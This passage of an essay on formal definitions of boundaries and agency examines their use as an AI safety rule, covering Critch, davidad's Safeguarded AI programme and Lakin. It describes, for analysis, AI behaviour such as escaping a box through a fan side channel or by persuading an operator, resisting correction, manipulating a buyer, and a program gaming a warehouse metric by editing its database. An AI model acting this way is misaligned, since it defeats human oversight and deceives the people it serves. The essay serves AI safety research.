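The exterior E is not an input to the rule. Critch then measures the rule's description error, which is zero exactly when the rule gives the true probabilities in every state of the world. He leaves the choice of measure open. One standard choice counts the extra bits it takes, on average, to record what happens using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. This error splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

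average error = I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P ) + extra error from a badly chosen rule

The conditional mutual information on the right is the infiltration for one step. No rule can therefore have an error smaller than the infiltration, so a perfect fit implies zero infiltration. For the transmitter that occasionally writes a bit into someone's head, the best rule treats the memory as a fair coin, and its error is the full 0.007 bits.

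A rule can predict a system's decisions with low error even when those decisions are bad. For example, "fly towards the light" may predict a moth very well. But Critch combines the errors over a period of time, and the rule no longer describes anything once the moth has flown into a candle. A rule can fit for long only if following it doesn't destroy the system.

A rock satisfies this condition well. The rule "stay as you are" predicts its shape and composition almost perfectly, and a rock that follows the rule remains a rock, often for millions of years. The rule doesn't predict the rock warming in the sun, and Critch's variables include heat. But a decision rule may depend on the passive boundary, so a modeller can use the laws of heat conduction instead. Whenever infiltration is zero, the true probabilities of the next interior and action depend only on V, A and P, so they form a decision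 rule with no error.

The condition can exclude rocks only if it restricts which rules count as decisions. Critch mentions some candidates, such as a rule that updates beliefs and then picks a nearly optimal action. He says the choice isn't crucial for his purposes, but it is crucial for telling a rock from a living thing. One could also ask whether the system's survival depends on its responses, which the description error doesn't measure. A bacterium might starve if it stopped responding to food, whereas a rock would last just as long without responding to anything.

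A company does worse than the rock because its employees read the news, fall ill and talk to friends. Much of what shapes its next decision therefore arrives outside its official channels, which counts as infiltration.

### Reading beliefs into a system's states

Another approach asks whether an observer can consistently treat a system's internal states as beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each state y a probability distribution over some hidden fact h. Suppose that h doesn't change, and that an input s moves the system from state y to state y′. The belief assigned to y′ must then be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

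ψ(h | y′) = φ(s | h) · ψ(h | y) / ψ(s | y)

Here φ(s | h) is the probability of the input s if h is true, and ψ(s | y) is the probability of s under the belief at y. If ψ(s | y) is zero, any new belief is allowed.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one when its input is +1 and down by one when its input is −1. Suppose the observer interprets it as working out which of two coins produces the inputs. One coin gives +1 three times in four, and the other gives it one time in four. Starting from even odds, each +1 triples the odds on the first coin and each −1 divides them by three. A count of k must therefore stand for odds of 3ᵏ to 1, and a count of 2 for 90% confidence. (The formula printed in their appendix contains a slip, but these numbers follow from Bayes' rule.)

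The same counter also fits a coin that gives +1 with a probability of either 60% or 40%, in which case a count of 2 means only 69% confidence. Nothing about how the counter works favours either interpretation. There may not even be a coin, because the definition requires beliefs to be consistent, but they don't have to be correct.

An observer can interpret an unchanging rock as a Bayesian reasoner that is certain of anything at all, because under Bayes' rule someone who is certain of something never changes their mind. Virgo and colleagues also point out that every system has a trivial interpretation, in which there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about.

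The test can also be too strict. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the input, so it must be the same whichever state the system lands in. If any state could lead to any other under any input, however improbably, then every state must stand for the same belief. If the counter had a one in a billion chance at each step of jumping to any number at random, it would no longer count as having beliefs about the coins. Random molecular motion may make a bacterium such a system. An approximate version of the test would help, but Virgo and colleagues leave that to future work.

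Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals because a system that only updates beliefs is not yet an agent. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden, actions affect the next state and the next observation, and each combination of state and action earns a reward. The system solves the problem if, in every internal state, it outputs the best action for the belief that the observer assigns to that state. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with a problem that it solves. The system never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

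The thermostat passes if "on" stands for the belief that the room is cold, "off" for the belief that it is warm, and the reward is for heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. The rock also passes, because its only possible output is automatically the best one.

Biehl and Virgo assume that someone has already specified the system's inputs, internal states and outputs, much as in a lens. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only the system's outward behaviour, so it doesn't need the internal states, but it still requires knowing which signals are inputs and which are outputs.

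### Every good regulator has a model, sometimes a trivial one

In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but their theorem showed this only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers all good regulators, but with a different notion of model.

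They consider an agent and an environment that change in discrete steps, without any randomness. An observer chooses a set G of acceptable joint states, which may concern the environment, the agent's own body or both. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of joint states such that:

- R contains at least one state;
- R lies entirely inside G;
- if the joint state is in R now, it will be in R at the next step.

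The beliefs in this theory are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. After each input, the agent should rule out the states that could not have produced the input and work out where the remaining ones lead. It may also forget some of what it has learned. The theorem is that R has the three properties exactly when these beliefs update consistently, at least one of them is not empty, and each of them implies that the goal is currently met.

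In a simple example, a thermostat's goal is to keep a room at 17 to 20 degrees. The only possible R is the six-step cycle described earlier, in which the thermostat is on at 17, 18 and 19 degrees and off at 18, 19 and 20. So the observer interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at one of the first three temperatures, and "off" as the belief that it is at one of the last three. If the thermostat is on and receives a reading of 17, the room must now be at exactly 18. But the thermostat's next state is "on" again, which the observer still interprets as 17, 18 or 19, so the more precise information is lost.

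If the observer widens the goal to 16 to 21 degrees, several choices of R are possible. Under the largest R, "on" stands for anything from 16 to 20 degrees. The thermostat's beliefs become vaguer, although the thermostat itself has not changed.

The proof is short because the beliefs are just another way of writing down R. This also makes the notion of a model very weak. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single, unchanging belief. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and expect many systems to fall in between. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

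Their definition also treats the agent and the environment alike, apart from a technical difference in how the two exchange signals, so one could equally interpret the room as regulating the thermostat. They accept that the observer chooses where to draw the agent's boundary, what the agent is trying to do, and how it achieves this. One of their suggestions for reducing the observer's role is to let G consist of the states in which the system still exists. Both a bacterium and a rock can be good regulators with this goal.

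### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

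Orseau and colleagues earlier proposed counting a system as an agent if assuming that it has a goal shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what the system actually does, so it may wrongly count the rock in the pipe as an agent. Their own test requires interventions.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability

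0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter can now move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, or change the ice, so that the mouse usually slips. Either change makes aiming left the better choice. If the mouse learns about the change and starts aiming left, its behaviour depends on the effects of its actions. As a further check, the experimenter can make the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by carrying it to a random square every time. Moving the cheese should then no longer affect the choice.

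Suppose someone replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still turns the device on below 19 degrees, which now makes the room even colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent under this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process would adapt to a different environment but the finished program usually would not.

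Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, extends this reasoning to reflexes and ants, which inherit their agency from evolution, in the comments on *Discovering agents*, a blog post introducing the paper. The same would probably hold for a bacterium. If someone replaced its food with a useless chemical that triggered the same receptors, it would probably keep swimming towards the chemical, although its descendants might eventually evolve to ignore it.

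The test relies on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes, and mechanism variables, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse chooses. Ryan Carey objected in the same discussion that nothing in a physical system labels its variables as one kind or the other. Everitt agreed that the method needs the distinction but argued that repeated trials provide it, since a change to a mechanism is one that applies to every trial. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, pointed out that people can change their whole policy in response to a single event, which makes the distinction less clear.

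*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related criticism that the test finds an agent in a model of the mouse when the model includes mechanism variables but not when it omits them, although the two models are essentially the same. The paper proposes measuring the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Everitt does not claim that anyone can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in their surroundings. He sees the test's main value as making informal arguments precise.

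### Systems that make their own boundaries

A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the membrane. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) bases its theory of agency on loops of this kind. It calls structures such as membranes and enzymes "constraints" because they channel the cell's physical processes. Constraints wear out at different speeds, and the cell has to keep renewing them, so a description of a single moment cannot capture this organization.

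They distinguish four conditions that other authors often run together:

- Autonomy means that the system renews the constraints it depends on, while matter and energy pass through it.
- Goal-directedness means that it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
- Agency means that it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness means that it can change the range of possibilities open to it, including what it senses, how it acts and what counts as success.

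López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that stable behaviour is not enough for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show it. They differ in where their standard of success comes from. A thermostat's owner chooses 19 degrees, and the thermostat isn't damaged if the room is freezing, whereas a bacterium that fails to control its internal pressure may burst. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat Markov blankets as tools for describing such systems. A blanket may describe how a membrane separates inside from outside, but not whether the cell makes the membrane. This seems right to me, and it explains why a blanket alone can't exclude the rock.

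A bacterium renews its membrane, whereas a rock does not repair its surface when a piece breaks off. The bacterium also anticipates in a simple way, by comparing the present concentration of food with that of a few seconds ago and continuing to swim if it is rising. A flame is harder to classify because its heat vaporises the fuel that keeps it burning, so it renews something it depends on but anticipates nothing. A company is also a borderline case, since it replaces its staff and repairs its offices but does not produce the people it consists of.

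This approach requires detailed knowledge of which parts make which others, and how fast. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose to establish this through experiments, but their list of measurable signs is still provisional. The theory may also be too narrow for some purposes, because a program that makes excellent plans but relies on people for its hardware and electricity would seem to fail the condition of autonomy.

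### How the tests compare

| Test | Rock | Thermostat | Bacterium | Company | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | passes | passes | roughly passes | poor fit | the four parts of the world and the permitted rules |
| Beliefs and goals | passes trivially | passes | at best approximately | at best approximately | inputs, states, outputs and a decision problem |
| Good regulator | passes trivially | passes | passes while it survives | passes while it stays solvent | agent, environment, goal and the set R |
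| Intervention | fails | fails without its designers | probably fails without its evolution | passes | variables, mechanisms and a way to change them |
| Self-maintenance | fails | fails | passes | unclear | what makes what, and how fast |

Only the last two tests exclude the rock, and they give different results for the bacterium. The intervention test checks whether a system acts as it does because of the effects of its actions, while the organizational account requires that the system keep itself going. People pass both, which may be why the two ideas are easy to confuse.

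The tests can also change where the boundary seems to be. Applying the intervention test to a thermostat on a wall gives an agent that includes a team of engineers, with no casing around them all. The organizational account comes closest to locating a boundary without assuming one, because one can follow the loop of parts that make one another and see where it closes. But the loop need not close at the skin. A spider makes its web, and the web catches the food the spider uses to make more silk, so the web may be part of the spider.

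## Respecting boundaries as a safety rule

If a machine could detect a person's boundary, its designers could forbid it to cross that boundary. AI safety researchers want such a rule because the obvious alternative is to give the machine a complete account of human values, and nobody knows how to write one. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) argues that boundaries are easier to specify than preferences, because observers can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information two sets of variables share, but can only infer a person's preferences from her behaviour.

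Outsiders will usually find a person's boundary before her preferences, because her preferences lie inside it. Preferences can also be visible, as in a simple program whose goal anyone can see by reading the source code. A more serious difficulty is that two observers will count the same bits only if they choose the same variables and time step.

### Critch's eight problems

The post belongs to Critch's *«Boundaries» Sequence*, which starts from a gap he sees in game theory and works towards the risk of human extinction. It takes eight known problems in AI safety and describes each in terms of boundaries:

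| Problem | The difficulty | In terms of boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Preference plasticity | People's preferences change, and an AI could change them | Letting something change your preferences opens a boundary to it |
| Corrigibility | An AI may resist correction | The AI should open its own boundary to corrections and leave people free to decide on them |
| Mesa-optimizers | A trained program may pursue goals its designers did not intend | The program breaks the simplified picture its designers rely on |
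| Containment | An AI may escape from the "box" meant to hold it | The box should limit the flow of information |
| Unscoped consequentialism | An AI may use any means to reach its goal | The AI should have a scope of work as well as a goal |
| Mild optimization | An AI may not know when to stop | "Enough" is what keeps a living system functioning |
| Impact regularization | An AI may cause harmful side effects | "Too much" is what violates a boundary |
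| Counterfactuals | It is unclear what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently | Change the active boundary, and treat exact copies as one agent |

The entry on mesa-optimizers applies the condition for causal abstraction to the simplified models that people plan with. Suppose a warehouse manager thinks of her stock as one number on a screen. If a program learns to raise the number by editing the database, she can no longer use it to predict what is on the shelves or to choose actions based on their effects. Critch counts this as a kind of boundary violation.

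Containment is the clearest example of what a formal definition would provide. Critch advises defining an AI's box by information flow and not by preferences, whereas some researchers have suggested that a well-designed AI would stay in its box because people want it to. Suppose a program runs on an isolated computer and may communicate only through a text terminal. The computer's internal state is the interior, and the terminal's output is the active boundary. At each step, the program speeds up or slows down the computer's fan according to a fresh random bit in its memory, and a phone in the next room detects the bit correctly nine times in ten. Exfiltration is then about 0.53 bits per step. An engineer who measured it would know that the box leaks without knowing the program's preferences. But exfiltration does not cover what appears on the terminal, so without the fan leak it would be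 zero even if the program wrote a message that persuaded the operator to connect the computer to the internet.

For impact regularization, a boundary would help to define a side effect. A cleaning robot that paid a penalty for every change to its surroundings would have to pay for removing dust. With boundaries, its designer could use a score such as

score = task reward − λ · Σᵢ infilᵢ

where i runs over the people to protect and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The robot could then move dust freely, but it would pay if varying amounts of its cleaning fluid seeped through someone's skin.

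Critch's examples go beyond people, though he does not give a formula of this kind. Enough highway repair means keeping the highway from damaging cars and their passengers. Too much includes moving money between companies without permission, or destroying a beautiful park to build a road. He thinks that bank accounts and parks have boundaries in the same sense as organisms. But the vacant lot next to the park has a boundary too, just as the empty disks on Pearson's grid had blankets. The definition therefore gives no reason to build the road through the lot instead of the park, and the designer still has to decide what i ranges over.

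### Safety without a full account of values

The software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made boundaries part of a plan for safe AI. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), calls the central assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It says that one can describe any possible course of events by a list of features f₁, …, fₙ, each of which is zero or negative, such that

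- people can understand the features;
- if all the features are close to zero, humanity very probably survives;
- an AI can very probably keep them at zero with technology within the reach of present science.

A feature could be, for example, minus the infiltration across one person's boundary, so that zero means no violation. davidad was optimistic about finding such features largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. He hoped for a property Q that fits between two extremes:

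everything humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ not killing everyone

The arrows mean "implies". The property on the right is too weak, because it would allow a machine to keep everyone in cages. The one on the left would require a complete theory of ethics. davidad's example of the middle property is that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

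Davidad does not expect boundaries to be enough. In a 2024 dialogue with the researcher Chris Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that a safety specification would also need separate entries for things like clean water and clean air. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes his view that respecting boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's boundary, which a machine would have to cross to help.

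The proposal resembles the libertarian theories of rights that philosophers have debated at least since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s. In those theories too, limits on what one may do to others come before the question of what would be best for everyone. The proposal adds the hope that these limits can be stated in terms a machine can check.

### From the 2022 plan to the 2026 programme

The Open Agency Architecture would divide an AI system into parts that people can inspect separately. Scientists and AI systems would build a mathematical model of the world that people can understand. People would then use the language of that model to state what they want, with help from AI systems. One program would search for a plan, and another would have to prove, before anyone used the plan, that it very probably keeps the features close to zero. The model would use ranges of probabilities, and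 the proof would have to hold for every probability in those ranges. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reports that davidad wanted to express most of the requirements in terms of violations of Markov blankets.

The compilation also quotes him naming "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite goal for an AI. Defending boundaries is a larger task than respecting them. An AI that only had to avoid committing violations could stand by during a murder, but requiring it to minimise all violations would give it a reason to police everyone. In the 2022 plan, davidad limits the larger task at first by counting only the effects of the system's own actions while it builds its infrastructure.

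*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* also contains the objection that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure humanity's survival. davidad defends formal rules by pointing to the law, where increasingly precise bright lines seem to have reduced bad behaviour overall. The comparison is fair, but legislators can amend a law after someone finds a loophole, while a rule meant to prevent extinction has to work the first time.

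Researchers met for two workshops on boundaries in 2024, one conceptual and one mathematical. Before the first, davidad hoped that Critch and other participants would work out "boundary protocols", or rules for when crossing a boundary is acceptable. He thought such protocols would be strictly better than his own version but could not see how to define them mathematically. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) is a participant's post about the mathematical workshop, held in April. No published definition of a boundary protocol seems to have followed.

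By then davidad was directing Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In March 2024 he noted that the programme's thesis had made his 2022 draft largely out of date. The programme has since moved further from the boundary rule. Its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, describes a £59 million effort to let AI systems produce software with mathematical proofs of correctness, and does not mention the boundaries of agents. Nora Ammann has replaced davidad, who is now a technical adviser.

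In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI has advanced faster than its founders expected and governments are less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". The programme now concentrates on tools for formal proof and on applying them, at first to cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. These projects test proofs about software and hardware, not rules about people's boundaries.

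The thesis does keep a place for safety specifications. One example it gives is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. A simple way to write this is

P(harm | the system acts) − P(harm | the system does nothing) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. Someone could define harm here as a boundary violation. Ammann instead proposes research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, so their judgement would do some of the work that davidad had hoped a natural boundary would do.

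### Lakin's version of the rule

Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* proposes that a boundary violation is infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. Its main hypothesis is that most, and perhaps all, active harm from AI consists of breaking through the causal separation between people and their environment. Murder breaks through a physical boundary, and mind control an informational one. Light entering someone's eyes is not a violation, because it acts on the brain only through the senses.

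Lakin admits that no human boundary is perfect. Viruses get in, and brain waves spread into the space around the head. But people work to reduce such leaks, much as a bacterium resists anything that would pierce its membrane while taking things in through its channels. On this view, a person wants to take in information and then decide what to do with it, rather than be sealed off.

Exfiltration is a matter of privacy. Garrabrant makes the same distinction in *Boundaries vs Frames*, where keeping outside features from controlling the inside preserves free will, and keeping information inside preserves privacy. It makes sense for a safety rule to treat the two separately. Every body gives off heat, which carries information about its inside, so a rule against all exfiltration would forbid even taking someone's temperature.

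The two are still connected, because information about someone's interior can give power over her. In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin says that if you could scan a person's brain in detail and simulate it, she would no longer be sovereign from your point of view. davidad suggests using boundaries to identify the humans in a world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI predicts them so well that it would more naturally treat them as part of the environment.

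### A bullet and a sunny afternoon

Measures in bits do not indicate how much harm is done. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to shoot someone. Knowing the result of the toss improves a prediction of her next internal state by at most one bit. Now suppose she sits in the sun while clouds cover or uncover it at random once a minute. Some of the light goes straight through her skin and slightly warms the tissue beneath. If that warming always reveals whether the sun was out, infiltration is one bit per minute, or 60 bits in an hour. A rule that added up infiltration would rate the hour in the sun as at least 60 times worse than the coin toss.

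A bullet or knife has to pass through the skin before it reaches the heart. If the state of the skin belongs to the passive boundary, and the time steps are short enough, everything the weapon does to the interior goes through the passive boundary. Infiltration is then zero, and the weapon counts as something the victim perceived under the formula.

A designer could respond by including only selected features in the passive boundary, such as light on the retina and sound at the eardrum, and counting the rest of the skin as interior. The bullet would then count as infiltration, but a hug would too. To choose the right features, the designer has to decide which influences people accept, and can't determine that by measuring information flow.

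Critch's decision rule gives a better way to tell the bullet from the sun. The rule that described the woman before she sat in the sun still describes her in the evening, but it would not describe her after a fatal shot. A safety rule could therefore penalise actions that cause a lasting drop in how well a person's decision rule describes them. It would still need a way to exempt education, which also changes how people decide, and a threshold for small effects. A commenter on the dialogue asks how much of a toxin one may feed someone before it counts as a violation, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol.

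### Manipulation through the proper channel

Speech reaches people through their ears, so it causes no infiltration no matter how much it influences them. Suppose Ann has to choose between two pension plans that are equally likely to have the lower fees. A friend tells her which one does, and she picks it. Her choice then carries one bit of information about the outside world, all of which came through her ears.

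Now suppose a sales program has a model of Ann good enough to predict how she will react to any sentence. The program earns a commission on only one of the two plans, with equal probability for each, and says whatever will make her choose that plan. Her choice again carries one bit about the outside world, and infiltration is again zero. The amount of information and its route are the same as in the friend's case, although the bit is now about commissions instead of fees. A rule that distinguishes the two cases would need to specify which influences help a person decide well by her own standards.

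A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argued that knowing an attacker can get in only through the front door helps little. The reader suggested that the only safe course against a superintelligent attacker might be to take in no input for a very long time. An attacker could take over a mind without sending it anything harmful, if the victim built a detailed model of the attacker to understand it and the model gained influence over her. Lakin agreed with much of this and hoped that a later proposal would address it.

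Critch clearly wants to rule out manipulation. Under his account of corrigibility, an AI must not interfere with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that makes her less able to decide for herself whether to correct it. But his formula for infiltration holds perceptions fixed, so it cannot detect interference with them.

### Harm from outside

A machine could starve someone without touching her by buying all the land around her house and building a high wall on it. Less would reach her than before, so a rule against infiltration wouldn't forbid this. Such a rule also wouldn't forbid killing her family or leaving her completely isolated.

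Besides the decision rule for the inside, Critch defines a "situation rule", which predicts the next exterior and passive boundary from the present exterior and boundary. An organism has a niche if its environment continues to behave in a way that lets it survive. A safety rule that protected niches as well as boundaries would forbid the wall. But every farm and new house changes somebody's niche, so the rule would have to specify how much of the world each person is entitled to. davidad instead adds a minimum to the specification, for example that everyone retains access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. This would handle the wall, but it is a rule about distribution and does not depend on the definition of a boundary.

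A rule against crossing boundaries also doesn't require anyone to help, though most people would blame a doctor who ignored a heart attack more than a farmer who didn't know what to do. One proposal from these discussions starts with a default that everyone minds their own business, then adds a limited number of agreements, such as a doctor's contract with her patients or a law requiring bystanders to attempt a rescue. These agreements would determine much of what the machine must do, so its specification would have to include them.

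### Surgery and consent

davidad's main reason for wanting boundary protocols is surgery. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut her open to remove a tumour, and an overzealous machine that protected every boundary would stop the scalpel.

Critch's answer uses the example of two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each one's decision rule leads it to open its membrane and keeps operating while it does, so he calls the exchange a crossing but not a violation. In general, a crossing does not violate the other party's boundary if it follows that party's decision rule.

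This distinguishes surgery from a stabbing, provided that we consult the patient's decision rule before the anaesthetic. It also allows consent to have limits. Critch compares a well-behaved AI to an electrician, who may affect your home through the repairs you have agreed to. An electrician who sets up your thermostat to email your mother from your account has gone beyond what you agreed to, even though he has touched only electrical equipment.

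Threats and lies are harder to handle, because Critch's decision rule describes what a system will do, whether or not its choice is free or informed. Someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint is following her decision rule, which includes giving in to armed robbers, and so is a patient who agrees to an unnecessary operation because her surgeon lied to her. The criterion would also let the sales program persuade Ann to sign anything. Doctors ask for informed and voluntary consent, but no one has yet defined either word in terms of V, A, P and E.

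The criterion is also hard to apply when there is no decision to follow. An unconscious crash victim cannot open her boundary to a rescuer, so one would have to ask what she would decide if she were awake. In euthanasia, the patient does decide, but her decision ends the process that made it. The commenter who asked about toxins also asks whether euthanasia must always be a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. Under Critch's criterion it apparently need not be, but his definition of a living system as one that makes decisions that keep it in existence seems to imply that it must be.

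### Whose boundaries count

A usable rule against crossing boundaries without consent has to protect a patient's boundary while ignoring the membranes of the millions of tumour cells that a surgeon destroys. davidad mainly has in mind the boundaries of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and perhaps those of nations and institutions.

Some readers of Lakin's work argued for including groups. If two friends act together closely enough to form a partly unified system, their friendship has a boundary of its own, and cutting off their contact damages it even if neither is touched. One reader suggested counting every possible boundary B with some weight w:

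total violation = Σ w(B) · infil(B)

with most of the weight on individual people. Lakin asked why one could not simply write the list of people into the system. The reader replied that this could serve as a backstop, but that a fixed list might omit dogs, or people who live outside the state that wrote it.

If the weighted sum gives every boundary equal weight, killing the bacteria in an infected wound counts as mass killing. Preventing an employee from resigning might protect the company's boundary at the expense of hers, and a friendship can end without anyone having done wrong. Choosing weights that handle all such cases means deciding whose interests matter and how much. That is still a smaller task than writing down every human value, but it is part of what the deontic sufficiency hypothesis was supposed to postpone.

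In some cases, law and custom already determine which boundaries to respect. The same commenter on the dialogue gives property rights and the sovereignty of communities as examples, and sees this as an advantage because engineers could build systems that respect the boundaries already protected by law. The commenter also asks when a fetus acquires a boundary of its own. Laws on this differ between countries, and measuring information flow is unlikely to end the disagreement.

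### Does respect for boundaries emerge by itself?

Critch suspects that respect for boundaries is more than one human preference among many. He conjectures that standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to emerge when many kinds of living systems share a world. Boundaries would then be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out to all of them. They would stand out because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to every observer, whereas one creature's tastes may mean nothing to another. His human example is the Belmont Report, a guide to the ethical treatment of research subjects that makes respect for their autonomy a basic principle. He calls the conjecture speculative but thinks there is a theorem to prove.

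One of his readers replied that boundaries are tools for coordination and that people have begun to mistake them for goals. The reader compared them to cars, which are so good for getting to places that someone might forget to get out on arrival. The reader added that too many boundaries lead to loneliness, and that two people locked in a tiny closet may be unable to keep any personal space. On this view, one should ask which boundaries suit a given situation and goal rather than start from existing ones.

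Another reader answered that a boundary in Critch's sense is not something people set up. Both positions are reasonable for different cases, since skin exists without any agreement but a garden fence stands where people agreed to put it. Critch gives openness an important role. He points to embryonic cells, which build a body by opening and closing junctions between them, and suggests that a theory of when cells open up could help explain when people should let others influence their preferences.

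If the conjecture is true, it may apply mainly to systems that need or can hurt one another. Paramecia respect each other's boundaries when they exchange DNA, but they also eat bacteria. An AI that no longer needed people and could no longer be hurt by them might have as little reason to respect their boundaries as a paramecium has to respect a bacterium's.

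## What a safety guarantee would still need

Even if people agreed on whose boundaries count and which crossings are harmful, a designer would still have to show that a particular machine will not make those crossings. The known theorems are not enough to show this, and difficulties arise even when there is only one person and one danger.

### Rare disasters

Infiltration is an average over everything that might happen, so a rare disaster barely affects it. Suppose that at each step the exterior has a one-in-a-million chance of being in a state that destroys a person's interior without going through her senses. In every other state, she carries on unchanged. For an observer who knows her present interior and boundary, the only open question is whether she survives, and the exterior settles it. Infiltration therefore equals the entropy of this yes-or-no event, meaning the average information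 in learning the answer. With q = 10⁻⁶,

infil = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q) ≈ 0.000015 nats

The transmitter that sometimes wrote a random bit into someone's memory scored more than 300 times as much.

A guarantee needs a measure that does not depend on how often the deadly state occurs. Channel capacity is the natural candidate. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can produce. Here the inputs are the exterior states, and the present interior and boundary stay fixed:

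C = max I( (V′, A′) ; E ), over all distributions of E

A distribution that gives the deadly state a probability of one half gives her an even chance of survival, so C is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The designer should also take the largest C over all states of the interior and boundary. Perrone (2022) notes in *Markov Categories and Entropy* that for conditional mutual information it is enough to check single values of the known variables, because no mixture of them gives a larger result.

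Capacity always equals the smallest worst-case error that Critch's decision rule can achieve, according to a standard theorem. The rule predicts a person's next state without looking at the exterior. The rule that fits best on average gives her a one-in-a-million chance of destruction. Its average error is tiny, but its error in the deadly state is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. The rule that minimises the worst-case error gives her a 50% chance of destruction. Its error in every state is ln 2, which is therefore the capacity.

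Pinsker's inequality turns such errors into limits on probabilities. For any two distributions P and Q, and any event,

|P(event) − Q(event)| ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 )

where D(P‖Q) = Σ P·ln(P/Q) is the relative entropy, a measure of how badly Q describes what P produces. If the capacity is C, moving from one exterior state to any other can therefore change her probability of death in the next step by at most √(2C). To keep this change below one in a million, it is enough for C to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats. This is a cautious limit. If one exterior state killed her with probability one in a million and the others never did, C would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

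Low infiltration implies much less. An exterior state with probability q can shift her risk from the average by at most √(infil / 2q). In the example this bound is 2.7, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Low capacity does not guarantee safety either, because capacity measures only the exterior's effect on the odds. Someone who had a 50% chance of dying at every step, whatever the exterior did, would have a capacity of zero.

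If every physically possible exterior counts, no human body has a low capacity. The useful result would be an upper limit on capacity over everything a given machine could bring about, but nobody has a general method for proving such a limit.

### Many small leaks

A one-in-a-million risk at each step grows to 63% over a million steps, if the steps are independent. At one step per second, a million steps take less than twelve days. A guarantee therefore has to cover the whole time the machine operates.

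The chain rule for relative entropy, which Perrone uses throughout, shows how the errors add up. For two variables X and Y,

D(P(x, y)‖Q(x, y)) = D(P(x)‖Q(x)) + Σ P(x)·D(P(y|x)‖Q(y|x))

where the sum runs over the values of X. One can apply the rule step by step to compare the real world with an imaginary one. In the imaginary world, the person's next state has the same probabilities given her interior and boundary, but the exterior has no further influence on it. Everything else works as before. The relative entropy between the two worlds' complete histories is then exactly the total infiltration, and Pinsker's inequality gives

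|P_real(harm) − P_imaginary(harm)| ≤ √( ½ · Σₜ infilₜ )

An infiltration of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per step can therefore change the probability of any harm by at most one percentage point over a million steps. To get this bound, we add up the infiltration over all the steps and then apply Pinsker's inequality to the total. Applying the inequality to each step first allows a change of 10⁻⁵ per step, which adds up to 10 over a million steps. That bound is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1.

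But the imaginary world may be just as dangerous as the real one. In the example, she still has a one-in-a-million chance of dying at each step in the imaginary world, though the exterior is no longer the cause. Her overall risk of dying is 63% in both worlds, so the difference is zero and the inequality does not protect her.

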